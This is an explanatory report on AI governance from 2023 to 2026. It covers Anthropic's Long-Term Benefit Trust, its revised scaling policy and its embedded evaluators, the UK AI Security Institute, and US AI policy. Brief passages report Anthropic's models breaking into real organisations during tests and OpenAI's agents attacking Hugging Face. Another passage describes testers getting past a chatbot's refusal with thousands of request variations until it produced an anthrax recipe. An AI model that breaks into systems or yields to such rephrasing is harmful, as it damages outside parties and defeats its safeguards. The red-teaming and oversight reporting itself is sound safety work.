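Results also affected Wang's position. In October, after Muse Wonder launched, the *Financial Times* reported that people close to Meta's AI work were naming him as a possible successor to Zuckerberg, according to Infobae's *Quién es Alexandr Wang, el joven prodigio de IA en Meta* (2026). He had long been forecasting superintelligence, but he now had a product that investors liked.

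## Anthropic's governance and its revised commitments

Seven people who left OpenAI in 2020 founded Anthropic. They needed investors, but planned from the start for an independent body that would eventually choose most of the company's directors. In 2023 Anthropic promised to stop developing more powerful models whenever its safeguards fell behind. It dropped that promise in February 2026 and eight months later gave outside evaluators desks in its offices.

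### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, but only stockholders can elect, remove or sue its directors, as Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains. Most stockholders want profit, so Anthropic created a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company. The Trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, which earns it nothing and mainly lets it elect and remove directors.

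The founders wrote an early version of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, called the Long-Term Benefit Committee, into their first investment documents in 2021, though it would not choose a director until 2023. Anthropic created the Class T stock after a later funding round, in which investors also got a new board seat of their own. The Trust would be able to elect more directors as time passed and the company raised more money, reaching a majority within four years at the latest.

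Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees. They were Neil Buddy Shah, who ran a global health charity and chaired the Trust; Jason Matheny of RAND; the alignment researcher Paul Christiano; and two other charity executives, Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors.

Anthropic said it needed the Trust because of "the unique challenges and long-term opportunities" it believed transformative AI would present. AI might harm or help people who had no contract with the company, and the law did not yet adequately address these effects. The Trust was supposed to stay out of ordinary business decisions and prepare for extreme events, for example by making sure that executives checked a model for catastrophic risks before releasing it. Anthropic gave no date for transformative AI, but the four-year schedule suggests it expected, or at least hoped,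 that the most important decisions would come after those four years.

The timing of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is good evidence that the founders planned ahead. They agreed on the idea in 2021, before ChatGPT set off the commercial race. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) described the finished design a few weeks before OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman, so that crisis can't have inspired it. The founders also had a more ordinary motive, since people who plan to sell large stakes in their company often want directors whom investors can't replace.

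### Who can overrule the Trust

Anthropic called the Trust an experiment and included a way to undo it. A large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority rises as the Trust gains power.

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a 2024 post on two online forums, objected that Anthropic had not published the details of the Trust and had never shown that it could do anything the stockholders disliked. If the supermajority of stockholders needed to abolish the Trust was small enough, a few big investors might be able to do so. Anthropic replied, in a response the author added to the post, that Amazon and Google owned no voting shares and would not count towards a supermajority. This answered the worry about those two investors but left the size of the required supermajority unclear.

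The post also noted that Matheny and Christiano, whom its author considered the two AI safety experts on the Trust, had both left. By July 2026 the trustees were Shah, the national security specialist Richard Fontaine, the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, and the former US Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, according to Quartz (2026). Quartz describes the members as selected independently of Anthropic's management, but Anthropic says existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company, which is somewhat less independent. The trustees know a great deal about running institutions under pressure, but they would have to rely on others to judge whether a model is dangerous.

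### What changed for the share sale

Anthropic submitted a draft prospectus in June 2026 and listed its shares on 19 November, raising $81.3 billion. For the sale, it created Founder LLC, through which the seven founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* quotes the prospectus, which describes them as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Barkett found the same role of steward in Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*.

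The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the Trust elects four of the seven directors, but HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that it elects only three freely. Other shareholders, led by the founders, elect another three. The Trust nominates the seventh, but can't appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control.

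Because the Trust can elect most of Anthropic's board, Nasdaq's rules treat Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempt it from the requirement to have an independent nominating committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic used this exemption to appoint its president, Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister, to the committee. The Trust's formal power over the board therefore helped a founder join the committee that can block the Trust's fourth director.

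This matters most in the kind of emergency the Trust exists for. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trustees can't dismiss Dario Amodei themselves. They would have to act through the board. If a simple majority decides, the three directors they can count on would need one more vote, from either the seventh director or someone the founders had helped elect. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi concludes that the founders and employees together can also overrule the Trust. He expects the founders' special share to last well past the date by which Anthropic expects the singularity.

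The new structure protects the company's mission from public shareholders, who can't outvote either the founders or the Trust, but it gives much less protection from the founders themselves. Seven founders share this majority, so none of them can decide alone, as one OpenAI founder could have with the 55% stake nearly granted in 2017. But the seven have worked together for years and may well agree when an outsider wouldn't.

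### Duties without dates

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy requires additional safeguards as models reach specified thresholds of capability and risk (Outlook India, *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). The original version arranged these in "AI Safety Levels", named after the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. In May 2025 Anthropic applied the third level to Claude Opus 4, adding protection against misuse and theft, because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

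Like OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the policy doesn't depend on anyone's timeline; if a forecast is wrong, the duties start earlier or later. However, the forecast still determines how much the company expects to give up by keeping its promise to pause. Suppose the safeguards for the next level take 18 months to build. If models will reach that level in three years, the company can finish in time and doesn't have to pause. If they will reach it in nine months, it has to pause for the remaining nine. A company therefore gives up almost nothing by promising to pause if its timelines are long, but a great deal if they are short and its competitors keep going.

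### The end of the promise to pause

Version 3.0 of the policy, a complete rewrite, took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic built it around two kinds of document, Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports, and dropped its pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor and Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

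Anthropic explained its reasoning more fully in June in *When AI builds itself*, warning that AI capable of building its own successor "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". According to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*, Anthropic argued that a company could easily pause by itself, but that this would mostly hand the lead to whoever kept going. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic supported a pause only if several well-funded laboratories in several countries stopped under the same conditions.

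Critics concluded that competition had outweighed Anthropic's commitments. Transformer titled its article on version 3.0 *The end of voluntary pauses*. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said he didn't consider the June statement a genuine call to slow down and thought Amodei wanted to continue at full speed. *Same Song, New Ticker*, on the software blog Tech Trenches, called the June offer "a pledge that never has to be kept" because at least one rival would always refuse.

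The condition about a lead is particularly weak in a close race. OpenAI promised in its Charter to stop competing if a suitable rival came close to AGI first, whereas version 3.0 requires Anthropic to pause only if it is well ahead. If the two companies are level, neither has to stop, even though each then has the most reason to cut corners.

The critics are right that competition explains the change. Anthropic's own argument is about competition, since a pause would be harmless if nobody overtook the company while it waited. But a belief in short timelines makes a pause more worrying, because a rival that gains nine months just before recursive self-improvement might never lose the lead. A company that thought transformative AI was decades away would have had less reason to drop the promise, although it might still have feared losing customers.

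### How much of the research Claude leads

In September 2026 Anthropic published a measure of how far AI had taken over its research. Claude "led" less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February and 26% in August, with people still supervising the work. Anthropic acknowledged that it used its own models to produce these ratings. A model might give too much credit to work that resembles its own, so the rise is more convincing if the same model rated both months in the same way.

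Anthropic also reported that it had found no sustained doubling in the pace of development, which can be consistent with the 26% figure. If Claude did that 26% of the work instantly and helped with nothing else, the remaining 74% would take as long as before, so the whole job would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. Claude would have to do half of the work instantly to double the pace this way. In reality, Claude also helps with tasks it doesn't lead, which increases the speedup, but people have to check its work, which reduces it.

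In the same month, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer. His description was stronger than Anthropic's finding, though a speed-up of less than twofold can still be drastic. METR's later estimate of the speed-up was too uncertain to show which description was better.

### The changes of summer 2026

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported. In a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments (simulated settings in which models practise tasks) for several weeks. It also reassigned about 150 engineers.

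The "Pacing the Frontier" letter then gave the argument for slower development a slogan, and Amodei (2026) linked to it in his essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that he had changed his mind about slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over a large share of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Earlier calls to pause had made little sense to him, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones of 2023. He thought an extra year or two would now be very useful.

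He proposed that each leading company let outside evaluators work inside it with access similar to an employee's, that companies in democracies agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek agreement with authoritarian countries. Anthropic committed only to letting in the evaluators. Altman soon promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Embedded evaluators could catch problems that the usual tests just before release miss. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face attack, which began much earlier in development. A dangerous model might also cause harm inside a company months before the public sees it. Apollo hopes to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the timing of the attack supports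 its argument.

Amodei's essay looks more like preparation than most statements in this field do. He described a recent change in his forecast, gave a period in which it could prove wrong, and announced an action by his company. But he also cited an accident, and safety had become a popular cause after Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned with a public warning. Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that some readers considered the essay marketing for the share sale.

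### Which commitments Anthropic has carried out

By early December 2026 Anthropic had acted on some of these plans and announced further ones:

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Pause of riskier training environments | Finished after several weeks |
| Embedded evaluators | Six METR employees have had access since October |
| Moving technical staff to safety and related work | Dozens moved in recent months, over 100 more moving |
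| Delay to training the next model | Under way until at least January |
| Two-week wait before a new model helps to improve later ones | Announced as an experiment |
| Limits on pace shared by companies or countries | Still a proposal |

The evaluators are the clearest success. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started. The team's six members have company computers, office space and internal tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors (CNA, *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*). METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, though Anthropic may remove narrow categories of information, such as customers' data and details of how its models are built. If METR thinks Anthropic has removed too much, it can object publicly (Clubic, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent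 chez Anthropic*).

UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* describes three levels of access for evaluators, with METR alone at the top. At the lowest level, the biosafety organisation SecureBio carries out narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

METR's freedom to publish has practical limits, since Anthropic cut parts of METR's report on research speed. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argues that both Anthropic and OpenAI have fallen short of employee-like access because they want to protect their intellectual property. Six evaluators may also be too few. Anthropic compares them to the examiners that regulators place in large banks, but Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that banks get whole teams of examiners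 with decades of established procedure. The evaluators can only report what they find, and neither METR nor anyone else outside Anthropic gained the power to stop a training run.

Amodei announced the delay and the two-week wait on 30 November, eleven days after the listing, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic postponed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, from November to January. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company wanted time to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment, and that it will wait longer if the work isn't good enough by January. Smaller research projects continued and will make up for some of the lost time. Amodei said no safety incident had caused the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development*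 (2026).

Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date. Anthropic had already told investors in its October prospectus that it was delaying a new model by more than a month, but it listed the delay among the risks to its business. A false statement in a prospectus can lead to lawsuits, so the delay is probably real. Customers hardly noticed it, because Anthropic had released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models ten days before the listing.

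After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it to improve later models, though safety and security research is exempt. Amodei wants a law that would make every leading company wait about 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls 14 days hopelessly inadequate and supposes that six more generations of Claude might follow once recursive self-improvement takes off. Over six generations, 14-day waits would add up to 12 weeks, and waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to between 12 and 18 months. Amodei's proposed law therefore comes close to the extra year or two he wanted in September, but Anthropic's own experiment doesn't. Even these totals overstate the delay, because researchers can keep using the previous model during each wait.

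### One forecast, two conclusions

Anthropic loosened one commitment and added a check on itself within eight months, and the expectation that AI will soon speed up its own development can support both decisions. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of a catastrophe is 10% if Anthropic stays at the frontier, 15% if it stops and less careful rivals take the lead, and 6% if all the leading companies slow down together. Anthropic should then refuse to pause alone, campaign for a joint slowdown, and accept evaluators, who would barely slow it down and could help verify an agreement. If AI is expected to speed up its own development sooner, all three decisions become more urgent.

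The example assumes that Anthropic is more careful than its rivals. If its rivals are equally careful, the 15% falls to 10%, and a pause by Anthropic alone would do no harm. Anthropic's leaders are badly placed to judge this, because almost everyone who runs a company thinks their company is better than its competitors. They can't settle the question with a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive. METR could help a little, but to compare the companies it would need the same access at OpenAI, Google and the others.

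Anthropic's recent conduct also weakens its argument that a unilateral pause achieves little. It delayed its next model without waiting for its rivals to agree, although thezvi had concluded from the prospectus that it would not slow down unilaterally beyond admitting evaluators. Amodei also says that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably lost much of a several-month lead by doing so. These delays are consistent with version 3.0 if Anthropic thought its lead was large enough to allow them. They would be much stronger evidence of conviction if Anthropic had been behind.

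On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary over safety and said it "will not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). The company had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so it could afford a longer delay. But it had also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for computing power, and these become harder to pay for with every month that passes without a new model. In January its executives will have to decide whether the safeguards are good enough to start training.

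## The United Kingdom's AI Safety Institute

The British government's AI Security Institute needs a company's consent before it can test an unreleased model, much as METR works inside Anthropic by invitation. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government launched the institute as the AI Safety Institute on 2 November 2023, 192 days after announcing £100 million for the taskforce it grew out of. The taskforce was first meant to help Britain use AI, but by the launch it had turned to investigating how dangerous AI might become.

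### A taskforce for growth

The UK government first mentioned the taskforce in March 2023, in a review of foreign and defence policy. The government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, published on 24 April, made a mostly economic case for it. Britain would build "sovereign" capabilities in foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT, and start pilots in public services within six months. Wide use of such systems might triple national productivity growth. Safety mattered mainly because people and businesses would not adopt a technology they didn't trust. The Next Web's *UK splashes £100M on designated AI taskforce* (2023) described the taskforce as a project to boost the country's sovereignty and competitiveness.

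Eleven days earlier, the *Financial Times* had published a much more alarming essay, *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, by Hogarth (2023), an investor in more than 50 AI start-ups. He wrote that what he had seen worried him. Longreads' *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI* (2023) quotes his warning that God-like AI could bring about "the obsolescence or destruction of the human race", and reports that he wanted companies to cooperate on safety and accept some government oversight. Al-Sibai reports in *Machine Learning Investor Warns AI Is Becoming Like a God* that a researcher had told Hogarth AGI could arrive at any time "from now onwards".

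The essay can't have prompted the taskforce, which the government had already announced in March. But Ian Hogarth was running it two months later.

### The turn to safety

On 24 May Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Their joint statement, the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), listed "existential threats" among the risks they had discussed. The three companies agreed to work with the taskforce. Sunak was still pursuing growth as well. Two days later he met Sundar Pichai of Google and discussed opportunities for the industry and Britain's ambition to be a science and technology superpower.

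In April the government promised to name the taskforce's chair "later in the summer", and on 18 June it named Hogarth. The announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, made safety research a key focus for the months before an international summit that Britain would host in the autumn.

| Date in 2023 | Step | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
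| 13 April | Hogarth's essay | |
| 24 April | £100 million for the taskforce | 11 |
| 24 May | Sunak meets the heads of three AI companies | 30 |
| 18 June | Hogarth becomes chair | 25 |
| 7 September | The taskforce takes the name Frontier AI Taskforce | 81 |
| 26 October | Sunak announces the institute | 49 |
| 2 November | The institute opens on the last day of the summit | 7 |

When the institute opened, it took over the taskforce's safety research. According to Markson (2023), in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology kept the search for new uses of AI in public services and the work on Britain's own capabilities. The institute therefore did not take on most of the work the government had announced in April.

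### What the government hurried

Sunak modelled the taskforce on the one that had bought Britain's COVID-19 vaccines. Hogarth reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, and had delegated authority to make decisions quickly. Sunak released one of his senior aides, Ollie Ilott, to run the civil service side. Ilott had led the Cabinet Office's COVID strategy team in the first year of the pandemic.

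The taskforce moved fastest in hiring. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) said that in June the department had about 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, who had three years' experience and had interrupted his doctorate to join. Eleven weeks later the team had 50 years of combined experience, and by 30 October it had 150. These totals don't give the number of people, but the growth was clearly fast. The taskforce also borrowed expertise. Its research director, Yarin Gal, kept his post at Oxford, and ARC Evals, which later became METR, was one of its first partners.

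Access to models also came quickly, because the companies offered it. By June they had promised the taskforce early or priority access for research, though no law required them to keep the promise. After almost eight months of operation, including its time as a taskforce, the AI Safety Institute reported that it had begun testing advanced systems before their release.

The government achieved this under its ordinary rules. The Treasury controlled the taskforce's spending as it did the rest of the department's, ministers answered for it in Parliament, and new staff had to follow the usual conflict-of-interest rules. Hogarth agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them. That is some evidence of conviction, though any investor who took the job would probably have had to do the same. The taskforce moved fast because the prime minister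 wanted it to, and a later prime minister might not give it the same priority.

The government's science office had to finish its paper on AI risks in time for the summit. It thanked more than 50 experts who had helped, "often with unreasonable deadlines" (GO-Science, 2023). Ministers had chosen the date of the summit, so the rush is weak evidence of when they expected dangerous AI to arrive.

### Fear, ChatGPT or leadership

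ChatGPT had plainly shaken the government. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (UK government, 2023), the institute's founding paper, called ChatGPT's release "a Sputnik moment for humanity". In *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, the technology secretary, Donelan (2023), told a House of Lords committee that the institute's mission was to "minimise surprise". A government that has just been surprised can want such an institute without having a timeline for AGI, or even while believing that nobody can make a good one.

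Hogarth did make a forecast, but it was about computing power. In evidence to the same committee (Communications and Digital Committee, *Large language models*, 2023), he said that the computing power available to a model had grown 100-million-fold in a decade and might grow another million-fold in the next, which he expected to produce "pretty breathtaking capabilities". These figures imply a doubling about every four and a half months over the past decade and every six months over the next, so he was assuming some slowdown. Asked whether language models were overhyped or underhyped, he chose underhyped, because people don't naturally think in exponentials.

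Other witnesses at the hearing expected far less of the technology than the person Sunak had chosen for the job. Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, said that no universal form of intelligence could ever dominate, and that language models reconstruct human conversation from human data. Ben Brooks of Stability AI, whose company released open models, thought that people focused on ever larger models were overlooking the many small developers building on open ones.

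The third motive was leadership abroad. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* gave the aim of cementing Britain's position as a world leader in AI safety. Because Google owned DeepMind, Britain had no major AI developer of its own and could lead more easily in testing models than in building them. The summit at Bletchley Park served this aim well. It opened with demonstrations by the taskforce, and 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed a declaration that AI "poses significant risks".

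ChatGPT and industrial policy best explain why the government set up a taskforce, but fear of dangerous AI best explains why the taskforce's purpose changed between April and June. A desire for growth alone would have given ministers little reason to appoint Hogarth, and they could have sought prestige by holding a summit without hiring a research team. The government's ambition to lead internationally explains the timing, and probably also why a temporary team became the world's first institute of its kind within a week of the announcement.

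Nagar and Eaves treated the institute itself as a sign that British officials feared large-scale harm. Hogarth's essay is better evidence because he wrote it before he got the job, but it records his beliefs, not Sunak's. Most of the other evidence comes from public announcements, which are weaker evidence than the private emails that show why OpenAI's founders wanted a company.

### The new name

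On 14 February 2025, the Labour government renamed the organisation the AI Security Institute. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would continue to study whether AI could help people make chemical and biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. A new team, working with the Home Office, would study criminal uses such as fraud and making images of child sexual abuse.

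The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the institute's work "won't change". Computer Weekly's *Government renames AI Safety Institute and teams up with Anthropic* quotes Hogarth, still the chair, as saying that its focus had been on security from the start. That is mostly true of the 2023 taskforce, which put heads of intelligence and national security on its advisory board. But the taskforce also brought in two specialists to design "social evaluations", and that kind of work became a lower priority for the institute after the announcement. Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’* overstated the change when it reported that the institute would drop its work on the risks of AI in favour of cybersecurity and crime.

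Politics explains the new name much better than timelines do. Donald Trump had returned to office less than four weeks earlier, and Britain had just joined the United States in refusing to sign a declaration on inclusive AI at a summit in Paris. When Kyle announced the change at a security conference, he presented it as a way to "unleash AI and grow the economy" and also unveiled an agreement with Anthropic. He did not say that dangerous AI was any closer or further away. A belief in short timelines could have justified a focus on the gravest risks, but would not explain why the institute took on fraud.

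### Under the Cabinet Office

In July 2026, a new Labour prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the department that housed the institute. He moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, along with responsibility for AI strategy and the use of AI in public services, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. Burnham also created a separate AI Taskforce in his own office to "unlock the opportunities" of AI for growth. Sunak's first taskforce had dropped this job, so in effect Burnham returned it to the centre of government.

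A forecast about AI is unlikely to have caused the reorganisation. The government said the whole reorganisation was meant to strengthen the centre and drive growth, and it also moved responsibility for equality, public sector fraud and local devolution strategy. In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, Dunlop called the reorganisation a mistake. She argued that the old department had been able to consider AI alongside other technologies, whereas the new minister for AI had responsibilities in two departments, neither of which ran the government's digital service.

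The AI Security Institute now describes its mission as giving governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI". It has roughly 100 employees and has received £360 million of government money, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a *New York Times* report from May 2026 in The Indian Express. Mint's *AI oversight* puts its annual budget at about £66 million. That is about £660,000 per employee, so much of the money probably pays for computing power and outside research. The institute's American counterpart gets about $10 million a year.

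Much of the institute's work is attacking models to test their safeguards. In one test that the *New York Times* watched, four experts asked a chatbot for the ingredients of anthrax. When it refused, they used a program to send it thousands of variations of the request until it gave them a recipe. The institute passes these results to the developer, which tries to fix the fault and reports back. The institute also studies how to prevent the harms it finds, publishes research and advises Britain's security agencies.

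### Testing without a law

The institute can't make a company do any of this. techUK (2024), the technology industry's trade association, explains that the institute is not a regulator, that its tests don't certify a model as safe, and that developers still decide what to release. *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, in The Indian Express, reports that access to models before release still rested on voluntary agreements in October 2026.

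For three years this worked better than one might expect. The institute found major gaps in the safeguards of every leading model it tested, and companies kept sending it models. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, the institute was the only government body outside the United States with access to the model, and it published its findings six days later. Developers get free advice from good researchers, and perhaps some protection against stricter rules.

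In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had reviewed them. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the request, in the same week that Burnham was promoting the institute at the United Nations. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute, saying that only American organisations could use it. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told MPs that it still had early access to other leading models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

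On 12 October the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Arranging this had taken weeks of talks with the US government and the companies, some of which were held at a gathering hosted by the King in Scotland. Narayan cautioned that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

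Ministers' promises of an AI law had meanwhile become less urgent. In June 2025 they told the House of Lords that they were still committed to legislation and hoped to open a consultation by the end of the year, as Westminster Brief's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* records. When peers asked again in July 2026, the minister pointed to a bill on regulation for growth and to the institute itself. The government's *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September 2026 listed no frontier AI bill. Three days earlier, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, had asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough after the attack on Hugging Face. In her letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she also objected that Matt Clifford, who had advised Sunak on the original taskforce, was taking a lobbying role at Anthropic while chairing a public research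 agency. He later resigned from the agency.

The boldest proposal came from outside the government. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) describes a bill to ban superintelligence, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI and introduced by the MP Alex Sobel in September. The bill defines superintelligence by its ability to neutralise or get round human authorities, so the ban would apply whenever such a system arrived. Bills from individual MPs seldom pass without the government's support.

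In his October speech Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and to consider amending a cybersecurity bill so that serious AI incidents and near misses would be reported. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, replied in IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the speech contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". Any duty to report incidents might fall only on the organisations that AI agents had attacked.

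The institute would have started much more slowly if Sunak had waited for a statute. At the Lords hearing in 2023, Jean Innes, the incoming head of the Alan Turing Institute, said Britain had taken 12 years after the first successful in vitro fertilisation, in 1978, to pass a law governing it. "We do not have 12 years," she said. Britain still had no frontier AI law three years after the Bletchley summit, so an institute that depended on one might not have tested anything by then.

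Ministers could have created the institute first and given it statutory powers later. A statute could let it demand models and records from unwilling companies, and perhaps delay a release. It would also make the institute harder for a prime minister to rename, move or close. The dispute over Mythos 5.1 is a poor argument for such a law, though. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but Anthropic was not offering Mythos 5.1 outside the United States.

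## The United States government, 2023 to 2026

The United States announced an AI Safety Institute a day before Britain launched its own and, like Britain, renamed it after a change of government. In autumn 2026 President Donald Trump ordered his officials to call all AI "Super Intelligence". He also created a Super Intelligence Force, the Justice Department formed a task force, and the Pentagon renamed an office. Some of these changes gave officials new duties, while others changed little besides the wording.

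### The AI Safety Institute and its successor

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden issued an executive order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, that required developers to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Outside estimates put every model then in use below that threshold. An executive order directs federal agencies under powers the president already has. It can't change a statute, and the next president can revoke it.

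Two days later, at the Bletchley summit, Biden's administration announced the AI Safety Institute. Sunak had announced Britain's only six days before, so the administration may have chosen the timing partly to avoid being outdone. The American institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops technical standards. Paul Christiano left Anthropic's trust to lead the institute's safety work. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test their models before and after release, though no law required it. Senators proposed a bill to establish the institute in law, but Congress didn't pass it, so a new administration could change the institute without Congress's approval.

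At least one senior official did expect AGI soon. Ben Buchanan, Biden's adviser on AI, told Ezra Klein of the *New York Times* in March 2025 that something close to it would probably arrive during Trump's second term. But he had left office by then, and Biden's order gave no date. Its reporting rule would apply whenever a company trained a model using enough computing power. The institute's budget of about $10 million doesn't suggest much urgency either, although Congress set the amount.

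Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179 (Federal Register, 2025), which made American dominance in AI the official aim. In February Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security".

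CAISI stayed inside NIST, gained no new power over developers, and kept much of the institute's work, including voluntary agreements with companies and tests of whether AI could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. Lutnick also told it to assess foreign AI systems and to resist foreign regulation that he considered burdensome to American companies. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation that found models from the Chinese company DeepSeek less capable and less secure than American ones.

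The election explains this conversion almost completely. Lutnick objected to regulation, as Trump had during the campaign, but didn't claim that dangerous AI was further away than Biden's officials had thought. By September 2026, however, the White House, which had mocked worries about safety, was treating early access to models as a matter of national security. It wanted its own officials to review new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before Britain's institute saw them.

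### The call for a Manhattan Project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, put AGI at the top of its annual recommendations. It urged Congress to fund a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project and dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission defined AGI as a system that is at least as good as people in all cognitive domains and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. This definition is closer to what most forecasters call superintelligence.

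The commission recommended two practical measures:

- Congress should let the government sign contracts lasting several years with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and should provide the money for them.
- The Pentagon should give the AI industry's supplies a "DX" rating, its highest priority, which obliges manufacturers to fill those orders before others.

The Army ran the original Manhattan Project at its own secret sites, whereas this version would mostly have paid private companies to work faster.

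The commission gave no date for AGI. Its argument depended on competition from China, and one of its members, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. The journalist Garrison Lovely objected that the report offered hardly any evidence that China's government was doing so. Robert Kahn had made a similar case to the Pentagon in 1982, when he warned of Japanese spending on AI, though he could point to a plan that Japan had published.

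Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that such a race would defeat its own purpose, because the belief that justifies it also makes it dangerous. A government has reason to race only if superintelligence would give the winner a decisive military advantage, but that prospect gives a country about to lose a strong reason to attack before the winner finishes. Haste also makes the winner more likely to lose control of its system. Even a winner that keeps control would hold enough power to threaten democracy at home.

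They conclude that the two governments face a problem of trust rather than one in which each gains by cheating. To illustrate with invented values, suppose each government values mutual restraint at 10, a race between them at 2, and holding back while the other races at 0. If racing alone is worth 12, each should race whatever the other does. If racing alone is worth only 6, because the winner might lose control or provoke an attack, each should hold back as long as it trusts the other to do the same. The dispute is largely about whether racing alone is worth more than mutual restraint, which nobody can measure.

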